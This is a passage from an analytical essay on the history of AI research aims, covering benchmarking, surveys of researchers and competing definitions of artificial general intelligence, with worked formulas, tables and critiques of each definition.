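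In 1982 Lighthill told the council that his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. He was not a neutral witness. Agar records that in October of that year Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, both of whom Lighthill had consulted, reviewed British AI and recommended a significant upgrading of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. The following year the government and industry began Alvey, a £350 million computing research programme that included "intelligent knowledge-based systems". It was mainly a response to Japan's plans for a new generation of computers. Funding for British AI was restored largely for category A, because ministers were worried about foreign competition.

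### Expert systems and cognitive science

Expert systems already worked when funders began to ask for useful results, so the turn to them is not a clear case of funders imposing an engineering goal. Feigenbaum and his colleagues began DENDRAL, their chemistry program, four years before the Mansfield Amendment. They wanted to explore how a machine could reason scientifically, and got early support from NASA. Lighthill himself called DENDRAL an excellent example of success.

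Money then helped it spread. Between 1972 and 1980, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, which helped doctors diagnose blood infections. They kept its medical rules separate from the part that applied them, so other people could reuse that part, called a "shell", with rules about another subject. Carnegie Mellon's XCON configured orders for a computer manufacturer. By 1997, more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use, according to a review that the National Research Council cites.

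Researchers with the scientific goal of explaining human minds were meanwhile building their own institutions. The journal *Cognitive Science* started in 1977, and the Cognitive Science Society held its first meeting in 1979. That year AI researchers founded the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Many people belonged to both groups, and the separation was not hostile. Newell was the AAAI's first president and also gave a paper at the cognitive scientists' first meeting. But the two groups increasingly had separate journals and conferences. They also had separate funding, since the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private charity, was spending millions of dollars on cognitive science.

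By 1996, modelling human cognition was one of the ten AI research areas in a list edited by Doyle. In 2019 Rafael Núñez and colleagues found that psychologists had come to dominate the main journal of cognitive science.

In 1986 Lighthill told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". He was half right, since much of the work on human minds did move closer to psychology. But control engineering and the other subjects that used AI never absorbed it. The people who stayed in AI went on studying techniques in general, an activity his account of the field had left out.

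### Cohen's count

Paul Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of Massachusetts, doubted that people in the field even agreed on how to work. Cohen and Howe (1988), in *How Evaluation Guides AI Research*, had already complained that researchers were wasting chances to understand the expensive systems they built. Cohen (1991), in *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, looked for evidence in the papers from AAAI-90, held in Boston in summer 1990. The 160 accepted papers had passed a strict selection, since the AAAI's preface to *The Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1990) gives the number of submissions as 926.

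One person read all 160 papers and left out ten that he didn't understand or that didn't fit the scheme. All but one of the other 150 presented a model, an algorithm or a system. Cohen called a paper *model-centred* if it dealt with algorithms or with formal models of a task or behaviour, and *system-centred* if it described a larger program built for a job too complicated for one algorithm.

| | Model-centred | System-centred | Both |
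|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 104 | 37 | 8 |
| Share of the 149 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Included some analysis | 79% | 43% | 6 of 8 |
| Had hypotheses, follow-up tests, or surprising or negative results | 22% | 11% | 5 of 8 |
| Demonstrated performance, if they described repeated trials | 91% | 36% | 5 of 6 |

The system-builders chose realistic problems, but 41 per cent of their papers described only a single example or none. Cohen opened his section on them with McCarthy's phrase "look ma, no hands". He pointed out that a program which produces some behaviour proves only that such a program can exist, which nobody had denied, and doesn't show why it works or when it will fail. The model-builders did more analysis, but 76 per cent of their papers used an abstract example or none, so they risked solving problems that never arise in practice.

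Cohen concluded that neither method was enough for a field whose goal is to design intelligent systems and predict their behavior. He wanted researchers to build a model of how their system should perform and then test it. In one of the eight papers that did both, Pollack and Ringuette studied a program that saved time by ignoring options that clashed with its existing plans. They varied how fast its surroundings changed and found a trade-off, which suggested new hypotheses about when ignoring such options helps.

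The survey involved a lot of judgement, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have classified the papers the same way. The ten missing papers matter less, because even if all of them had combined the two methods, the share doing both would have risen only to 18 of 159, or 11 per cent.

It is less clear that different goals caused the split. Cohen counted methods, and both models and systems can serve either science or engineering. An engineer needs models to predict whether a bridge will stand up, and Newell built Soar, a very large system, as a theory of the mind. Training, taste and the difficulty of covering both methods in a few pages could also explain the pattern.

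### Nilsson's call to return to generality

Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, was more worried about the purpose of this work. He wrote that AI had begun with the main goal of matching people's general problem-solving ability, and had then shifted towards "performance programs", which are highly competent in a narrow area. He claimed that the field was starting to move back towards general, humanlike competence, and that the new programs would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. His position is surprising because he had called AI an engineering discipline in 1971.

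He described the design very well, since a present-day AI agent built on a language model calls a calculator, a search engine or a theorem prover as needed. But his timing was poor, because for most of the next fifteen years the field concentrated on statistical methods for well-defined tasks. In the 2000s a small community took up general intelligence under the name AGI. Most researchers returned to the goal only after large neural networks had begun to show some generality, apparently in response to those results.

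### How scores became the standard

A dispute about speech recognition helped establish the field's usual criterion of success. In 1971 ARPA began a five-year programme, at $3 million a year, to build a machine that understood continuous speech. The head of its computing office wanted the machine to recognise 10,000 words spoken by anyone. An advisory group that included Newell recommended a 1,000-word vocabulary on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a few people. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to this target and may have beaten it. But nobody had agreed the details of the test in advance, so researchers and ARPA managers disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded, and ARPA cancelled the planned second phase.

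When the agency returned to speech on a large scale in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand. The government's standards bureau helped to run annual evaluations, in which every team worked on the same recordings. The usual measure for this kind of test is the word error rate. If the correct transcript has $N$ words, and the program substitutes $S$ of them, deletes $D$ and inserts $I$ extra ones, then

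$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

A program that transcribes "recognise speech" as "wreck a nice beach" makes two substitutions and two insertions in a two-word phrase, so its word error rate is 200 per cent.

This arrangement settles arguments quickly. A team can't choose flattering examples, and a newcomer with a better method can show that it's better without first winning over the experts. According to the National Research Council, all the participants rapidly adopted whatever worked best, and the techniques soon reached commercial products. Critics thought the arrangement also narrowed the range of approaches that people tried.

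Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, treat benchmarking as the turning point in AI's history. They argue that researchers in most sciences judge results slowly and by many standards, including simplicity, explanation and theoretical interest. Benchmarking replaced these with predictive accuracy on tasks that mattered to sponsors. They think AI made its most dramatic progress after, and largely because, it gave up the autonomy to judge results by its own standards. The drawback, in their account, was a "monoculture" of ever-larger neural networks that crowded out other lines of research.

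A standard of this kind mainly serves the engineering goal. The word error rate doesn't depend on how a program works, so a system that explains nothing can beat one based on an elegant theory of hearing. Some benchmarks can also test theories about people. Maia's designers, for example, scored it on how well it predicted human chess moves. But most of the influential benchmarks rewarded the right answer, however the system got it.

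It is harder to say how much of the progress benchmarks caused. The most famous case is ImageNet, an annual contest that began in 2010, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. In 2012 a neural network designed by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton left the right answer out of its top five guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Vision researchers switched to neural networks within a few years, and might have done so more slowly without such a clear result.

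But similar networks had been reading handwritten digits since about 1990. By 2012 there were far more labelled pictures, as well as cheap graphics processors made for video games. The team trained its network on two of these processors in under a week. The contest can explain why the network attracted so much attention, but the network would probably have failed without the data and the hardware. Koch and Peterson also give the data and hardware much of the credit for the rise of deep learning.

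### What influential papers valued

In 2022 Abeba Birhane and colleagues published a study of what machine-learning researchers said in favour of their own work. They took 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They went through the main argumentative sections sentence by sentence and noted every quality that the text presented as a merit. They found 59 such values. These were the most common:

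| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

"Generalisation" here usually means doing well on new examples, often of the same kind, and has little to do with general intelligence. Only 15 per cent of the papers linked the work to a social need, and 1 per cent discussed possible harm. The share of papers with a company-affiliated author rose from 24 per cent in the earlier period to 55 per cent in the later one.

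These figures describe the field before chatbots became popular. They fit the view that measured performance had become the standard, especially when compared with AAAI-90, where only 24 of 150 papers compared the performance of different techniques. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different kinds of papers and different rules. A paper counts towards the 96 per cent even if it praises performance only once, and someone who wants to understand learning may still report a good score because reviewers expect one.

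The study doesn't show that companies caused the emphasis on performance either. Companies had good reasons to hire people whose methods already performed well, and they could pay for the computers those methods needed.

### What researchers say they want

Surveys suggest that many researchers are uneasy with the standards they work under. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues questioned people who work on language technology. Of the 327 respondents who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues, 88 per cent agreed that it focused too much on benchmarks, and 72 per cent that it focused too much on scale. The survey also asked people to guess what their colleagues thought. Only 17 per cent believed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but the average guess was 47 per cent. Researchers may sometimes pursue a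 goal partly because they think everyone else believes in it. (This was a few months before ChatGPT, and many of them have probably changed their minds about scale.)

Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences. About 70 per cent thought society should prioritise research on AI safety more than it did at the time.

The AAAI's presidential panel on the future of AI research published its report in March 2025, including a survey that 475 people answered. Of the respondents to a question about evaluation, 75 per cent agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research, and 8 per cent disagreed. When asked to choose between pursuing AGI directly and designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, 77 per cent gave priority to the latter.

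About two-thirds of the respondents worked at universities and fewer than a fifth at companies, which own most of the computers that the largest models need. The majority view may therefore have little influence on what gets built. The question was also strange, because a person could want both AGI and an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. Both options were about what to build, so a researcher who mainly wanted to understand intelligence could not say so.

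## Definitions of artificial general intelligence

The term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) first appeared in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and AGI had implications far beyond the "revolution in military affairs" the Pentagon was then expecting. He used the term for systems that match or exceed the human brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can take over almost any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

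A few years later, some AI researchers arrived at the same name without having heard of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book "in 2002 or so" on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-authored, dates the suggestion to 2001. Peter Voss, who was starting a company to build such machines, said on an Intel podcast that he, Legg and Goertzel chose the title together. Psychologists already used "general intelligence" to mean whatever lies behind a person's scores on many different mental tests.

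The group wanted a name for the field's original ambition, which most researchers had given up for narrower tasks. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that in the 1990s people thought you were "a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines. His book with Pennachin described AGI as having some self-understanding and self-control, solving complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learning to solve problems it didn't know about when it was created. This description didn't require AGI to match human ability, and Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

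In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google draws a related distinction between how general a system is and how able it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Anyone who defines AGI therefore has to specify a range of tasks, a level of performance, and usually some people to compare the machine with. The definitions below differ on all of these.

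### Doing people's jobs

Nilsson, who had called for a return to general programs in 1995, proposed an *employment test* in 2005. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, quote his standard that a system with human-level intelligence "should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid". The test measures progress as the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. It compares machines with people who hold those jobs, and employers already use exams and trial periods to judge whether someone is good enough.

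A thousand separate machines, each built for one occupation, would get full marks, although none of them would be general. Nilsson saw this and recommended building systems that could be taught new jobs, but such a system could get the same score as a collection of specialised machines. The list of jobs also has to stay fixed, because a list of current jobs would leave out work that machines have already taken over. Push buttons, for example, have replaced nearly all lift operators.

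OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a higher standard, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, or whether physical work counts. Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could assess whether a system meets this definition, because the set of tasks keeps growing. That seems too strict, since a good sample of tasks could be enough, just as statisticians measure inflation without pricing every product. The word "autonomous" causes a different problem. A system that did every job better than people but waited for a person's approval before each important step would arguably fail the definition because of how its owners had chosen to run it.

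The $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly adopted for AGI does not compare machines with people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the iPhone as an example of a narrow technology that earns billions, and Apple's profit from it has been several times the threshold.

In October 2025 the two companies announced new terms under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The announcement didn't include criteria for the panel to use, so the companies had replaced a crude but checkable number with a procedure. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that whoever sets the definition also determines when someone can announce AGI, which can affect company valuations and regulation. On this view, a proposed definition should come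 with a record of who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it. Requiring an expert panel settles only who certifies the result.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to any machine or animal, whatever its senses or body. They reduced a large collection of informal definitions to the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

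In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If it guesses right, it keeps the coins. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were badly biased and change its guess. Almost any game, test or problem fits this pattern. The measure is

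$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
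- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A random string of that length almost certainly has no short program.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

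There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. If an intelligence test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k = 1$ to $4$, and 58 for $k = 5$. People who answer 10 are using the razor, perhaps without noticing, and agents that do the same score higher under this weighting.

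The effect is large even with only two environments. Suppose their complexities are 2 and 5 bits, so that their weights are $2^{-2} = 0.25$ and $2^{-5} = 0.03125$.

| | Reward in the 2-bit environment | Reward in the 5-bit environment | Plain average | $\Upsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.228 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.153 |

Agent A's score is $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.03125 \times 0.1 \approx 0.228$. Agent B has the better plain average and does far better in the more complex environment, but its score is clearly lower because that environment takes three more bits to describe and so has an eighth of the weight. Even a perfect 1.0 in the 5-bit environment would raise B's score only to 0.156. An environment that took 1,000 bits to describe would have a weight of about $10^{-301}$, so the measure depends almost entirely on how an agent does in very simple environments.

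This weighting gives some sensible results. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score very low, because chess has a small weight and the machine can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed would score higher. But the weighting may underrate people. Legg and Hutter admit that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because human brains are specialised for a complicated physical world. A measure of general intelligence that ranked an ordinary adult below a small statistical program would be hard to accept.

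No program can calculate $K$ in general, so nobody can compute $\Upsilon$ exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it "only asymptotically computable". They estimated it by running agents in a large random sample of environments. The ranking can also change with the choice of reference computer, though Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent machines. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the use of many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the formula. In the example above, A ranks ahead of B only because of the weights, so a reader who doesn't accept the razor has no reason to accept the ranking.

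### Learning efficiently

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. Simplified a good deal, his formula is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

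*Priors* are what the system knew at the start, and *experience* is what it has seen since. *Generalisation difficulty* is high when the new situations differ a lot from those it practised on. Suppose two systems each start with 10 units of prior knowledge and reach the same skill on the same task. If one needs 90 units of experience and the other 990, their totals are 100 and 1,000, so the first is ten times as intelligent on that task. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, similarly told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better.

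Chollet also published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help much. Solvers are compared with ordinary people. Aguilera Briones reports that in the 2025 competition, which used a harder version called ARC-AGI-2, the best entry solved 24 per cent of a hidden set that people find easy.

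The test measures only part of the definition, because the basic score counts right answers and ignores the resources used to reach them. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model solved 75.7 per cent of one set of the original puzzles, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computation. The organisers have since reported the cost per puzzle alongside the score.

A system with narrow abilities can score well on the test. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, with only 7 million parameters, solved about 45 per cent of the original puzzles, more than many large language models did at the time. It had trained on puzzles of this kind and could not hold a conversation or write a program. Chollet's definition avoids this problem by averaging over a range of tasks, but his test covers only one.

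A machine that had learned to do every human job from an enormous archive, but could learn nothing more, would do extremely well on Nilsson's test and badly by Chollet's definition. Which assessment seems right depends on whether one cares more about what the machine can do today or how well it handles new problems.

### DeepMind's levels and faculties

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which treats performance and generality as separate dimensions. An *Emerging* system equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person, and a *Competent* one reaches at least the median of skilled adults. *Expert* and *Virtuoso* systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a *Superhuman* one outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow version and a general one, which covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.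 Deep Blue, for example, was a narrow Virtuoso system. The team placed the leading language models of the time at Emerging AGI and thought Competent AGI was closest to what most people had meant by "AGI".

The standard is stricter than it sounds because "skilled adults" are people who already have the skill in question. An ordinary nurse may be competent at nursing but would be well below the median lawyer at law and the median translator at translation. If the range of tasks includes many specialities, a perfect machine copy of that nurse would be only an Emerging AGI.

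The levels came without a set of tasks to measure them. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, proposed a way to choose some. They divide cognition into eight basic faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. "Generation" means producing speech, text or movements, and "metacognition" means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking. Evaluation has three stages:

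1. Give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions it can't have seen in training, and have an independent party check the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

The comparison group is now broader than it was in 2023, so the nurse's copy would do much better. The result is a profile of ten figures with no total. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

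They describe a system that is above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of the people would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in $2^{10}$, or 1,024, would be. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be larger, but the system would still be more consistently good than a typical person.

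The profile leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware, so Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure it separately. A system that took six hours to reply could therefore have an excellent profile and be useless in conversation. They also test the whole system, including any tools that come with it, and accept the awkward result that a model seems more intelligent when someone builds better software around it. Good tests do not yet exist for several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. The article cites Marr for the distinction between what a system does and how it does it, but a list of abilities is much less than he wanted from a computational theory, which also has to explain why the system computes what it does.

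### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as a system that has at least as wide a range of mental abilities as a well-educated adult and is at least as good at using them. They base their tests on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten abilities in the definition to a list of sixteen, from which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of a system's score, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

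| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

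A third of GPT-5's gain came from seeing and hearing, for which GPT-4 had scored zero. Neither model could store new long-term memories, which the test measures with everyday tasks such as recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day or laying out a balance sheet by a rule agreed that week. Both models also scored none of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts, which are part of the retrieval score.

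Developers often make up for a model's poor memory by giving it a huge amount of text to read at once or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because they hide the weakness without fixing it. They disagree here with the DeepMind team, whose rules count built-in tools. An assistant that looked up its past conversations in a diary might do well on memory under DeepMind's rules, but Hendrycks and colleagues would suspect a contortion. People keep diaries too, but a healthy person can remember that morning's conversation without one.

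Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead. A system could score 90 per cent and still be unable to remember anything new, so they recommend reporting all ten figures. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries to fix the total by using geometric means, which are calculated by multiplying the scores and taking a root, so that one very low score pulls down the result. GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, popular culture and current affairs. Its ordinary average is 80, but the paper gives its geometric mean as 6.3.

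That figure is less informative than it looks. The geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero, so the calculation must have replaced zeros with a small number. Working backwards from 6.3 gives 0.0001 for that number. If it had been 1, the result would have been about 40. The method does expose gaps, but the size of the penalty for a zero score is arbitrary.

Equal weights can also misjudge a person. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, graduated from Radcliffe College and wrote a dozen books. She was a well-educated adult, but she would have lost about a quarter of the total points because the test scores vision, hearing and the parts of working memory that rely on them. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors, but in her case the test would measure both. They acknowledge that other weights could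 be reasonable.

### Can do or can learn

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, compare definitions along two axes. One is whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The other is the range of tasks, from anything at all to important things that people can do. Most of the definitions above can be placed like this, though not always where Goldfeder and colleagues would put them:

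| Range of tasks | Can do | Can learn to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | | Universal intelligence |
| Anything important | | Superhuman adaptable intelligence |
| Anything humans can do | DeepMind's levels and faculties; the ten abilities | Skill-acquisition efficiency |
| Important things humans can do | Employment test; OpenAI's charter | |

The profit threshold isn't in the table because it doesn't mention any tasks. The empty cell at the bottom right would suit the teachable worker that Nilsson wanted people to build, but not the test he proposed. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, meaning a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns, but they leave open what counts as useful.

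Universal intelligence fits better under learning than under doing, where it has been placed, because the agent enters each environment without knowing which one it is in, and rewards count from the first turn. For example, an agent that had to guess how many tossed coins would land heads, but couldn't learn, would keep guessing one however biased the coins were.

Goldfeder and colleagues also reject universal intelligence as unfeasible, citing the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method beats any other when averaged equally over all possible problems. But Legg and Hutter give simple environments far more weight, which allows one agent to be better than another. Their formula also sets no pass mark, so it doesn't matter that no real machine could reach the maximum score.

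Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling a system general is meaningless without specifying the tasks, how often each comes up, what counts as success, and how much time, memory and computation the system may use. The term "human-level" does not specify these, because people differ enormously and are adapted to a narrow set of problems.

Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer qualify as an AGI. Replacing 1 per cent of the tasks can lower an average score by at most one percentage point, so only a system already close to the pass mark would lose its status. A slight change to every task, such as rewording all the questions, is more worrying because a brittle system might then fail most of them.

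The definitions involve so many choices that they can easily classify the same machine differently, and better data about the machine's abilities can't settle a disagreement about which abilities count. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on performance supported the claim. DeepMind's levels, the ten abilities and skill-acquisition efficiency did not, and applying the economic definitions required evidence about whether machines were actually replacing workers. One person did all the classifying and scoring, so the details are open to dispute, but the general result is what the table would lead one to expect.

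### Do benchmark scores support one general factor?

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in an older, more technical sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. To explain this, he proposed a single underlying factor, *g*. In a typical set of human tests, the strongest common factor accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores.

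In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a similar factor in language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though 58 per cent of the scores are missing. For the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairwise correlations are positive, and they average 0.82. The five main benchmarks test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among the 19 models with scores on all five, one factor accounts for 90 per cent of the variation.

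Some of this arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks rise together over time. When Krakauer removed this trend, the share fell to 77 per cent, which is still higher than in people. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had found 66 per cent in a much larger sample of 591 models. They preferred to call the factor "achievement" because it seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems. Models also learn from much the same text, which could produce a common factor without any common ability.

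Krakauer argues that the factor has weakened. It accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when every company was training larger models in much the same way. It accounted for 77 per cent among models from the following six months, when companies had begun to specialise. Each group had only seven models, however, and statistical tests confirm only one factor in each period. A second factor may have appeared with the later reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but only four of them had the necessary scores, too few to test.

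After subtracting the general factor, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This might suggest that models trade one ability against another, but most of it follows from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so each model's five remainders have to add up to about zero, and if one is high, others must be low. If the benchmarks have similar amounts of variation left, the average correlation has to be about $-\tfrac{1}{4}$, whatever the models are like. The pattern within that average may still mean something. Competition mathematics goes with graduate-level science, for example, and school arithmetic with programming.

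The benchmark scores support one strong general factor, and the evidence that it is breaking up is weak. But a strong general factor doesn't make the models general in the sense that definitions of AGI require, because correlations between scores can't reveal a weakness that every model shares. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. If every model in the sample had done the same, a memory benchmark would show no variation and drop out of the analysis, and the general factor would look as strong as before.

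## Whether AGI has been reached, and whether it should be the goal

Several well-informed people have said that AGI already exists, and others who accept much the same evidence have said that it doesn't. Researchers who agree about whether AGI has been reached can still disagree about whether it is a good goal for the field.

### The case that AGI is here

In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the best-known early argument that AGI had been reached, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, a computer built in 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but historians now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

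They thought the models were already general in their topics, tasks, kinds of data, languages, and ability to follow new instructions. The last of these matters most for the argument. A user could invent the word "equiantonyms" for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take", and ask for more. Nobody had trained the models on that task, whereas the expert system MYCIN could only advise on infections.

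Agüera y Arcas later told Musser that learning to predict text might lead this far because language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can learn an open-ended range of other tasks. People are different, since someone who loses speech through brain damage may still play chess or do mathematics.

Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, replied that breathless predictions were nothing new, recalling that Minsky apparently thought in the 1960s that one summer would be enough to solve computer vision. Past failures don't show that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were wrong to say AGI had arrived. They weakened their own claim more by admitting that the models invented court cases, made simple arithmetic mistakes, and were not fit to practise law or medicine even though they passed the exams. The DeepMind team that called the same models "Emerging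 AGI" held much the same view of them, so the argument in 2023 was largely about whether a low level of general ability should be called AGI.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a stronger claim in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and argued that current language models have it. Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, explains that they sorted the evidence into three levels:

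1. *Turing-test level*: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. *Expert level*: gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. *Superhuman level*: revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make.

Chen and colleagues thought the best models had reached the expert level. They wanted to judge machines' intelligence from behaviour, as people judge one another's. They did not require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike way of working.

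Several philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin pointed to Block's look-up machine, and added that an inference from behaviour to intelligence should use everything we know. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. But if she knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing imitations, she would be right to look more closely, and this would not be prejudice against imitations. The comparison gives us a good reason to examine AI systems more closely, but it doesn't settle whether they are intelligent.

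Daniel Story noticed a different problem. Chen and colleagues defined general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismissed the requirement that it have a body as a bias in favour of humans. But humans use their minds partly to control their bodies, so Chen and colleagues needed a reason to leave that ability out.

They also answered the complaint that models need far more data than children do. A chess master who took ten years to learn the game, they wrote, is just as good as one who took a single year. The two do play equally well, but Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently someone acquires a skill, and by that definition the faster learner is much more intelligent. The answer will therefore satisfy only readers who already define intelligence by performance.

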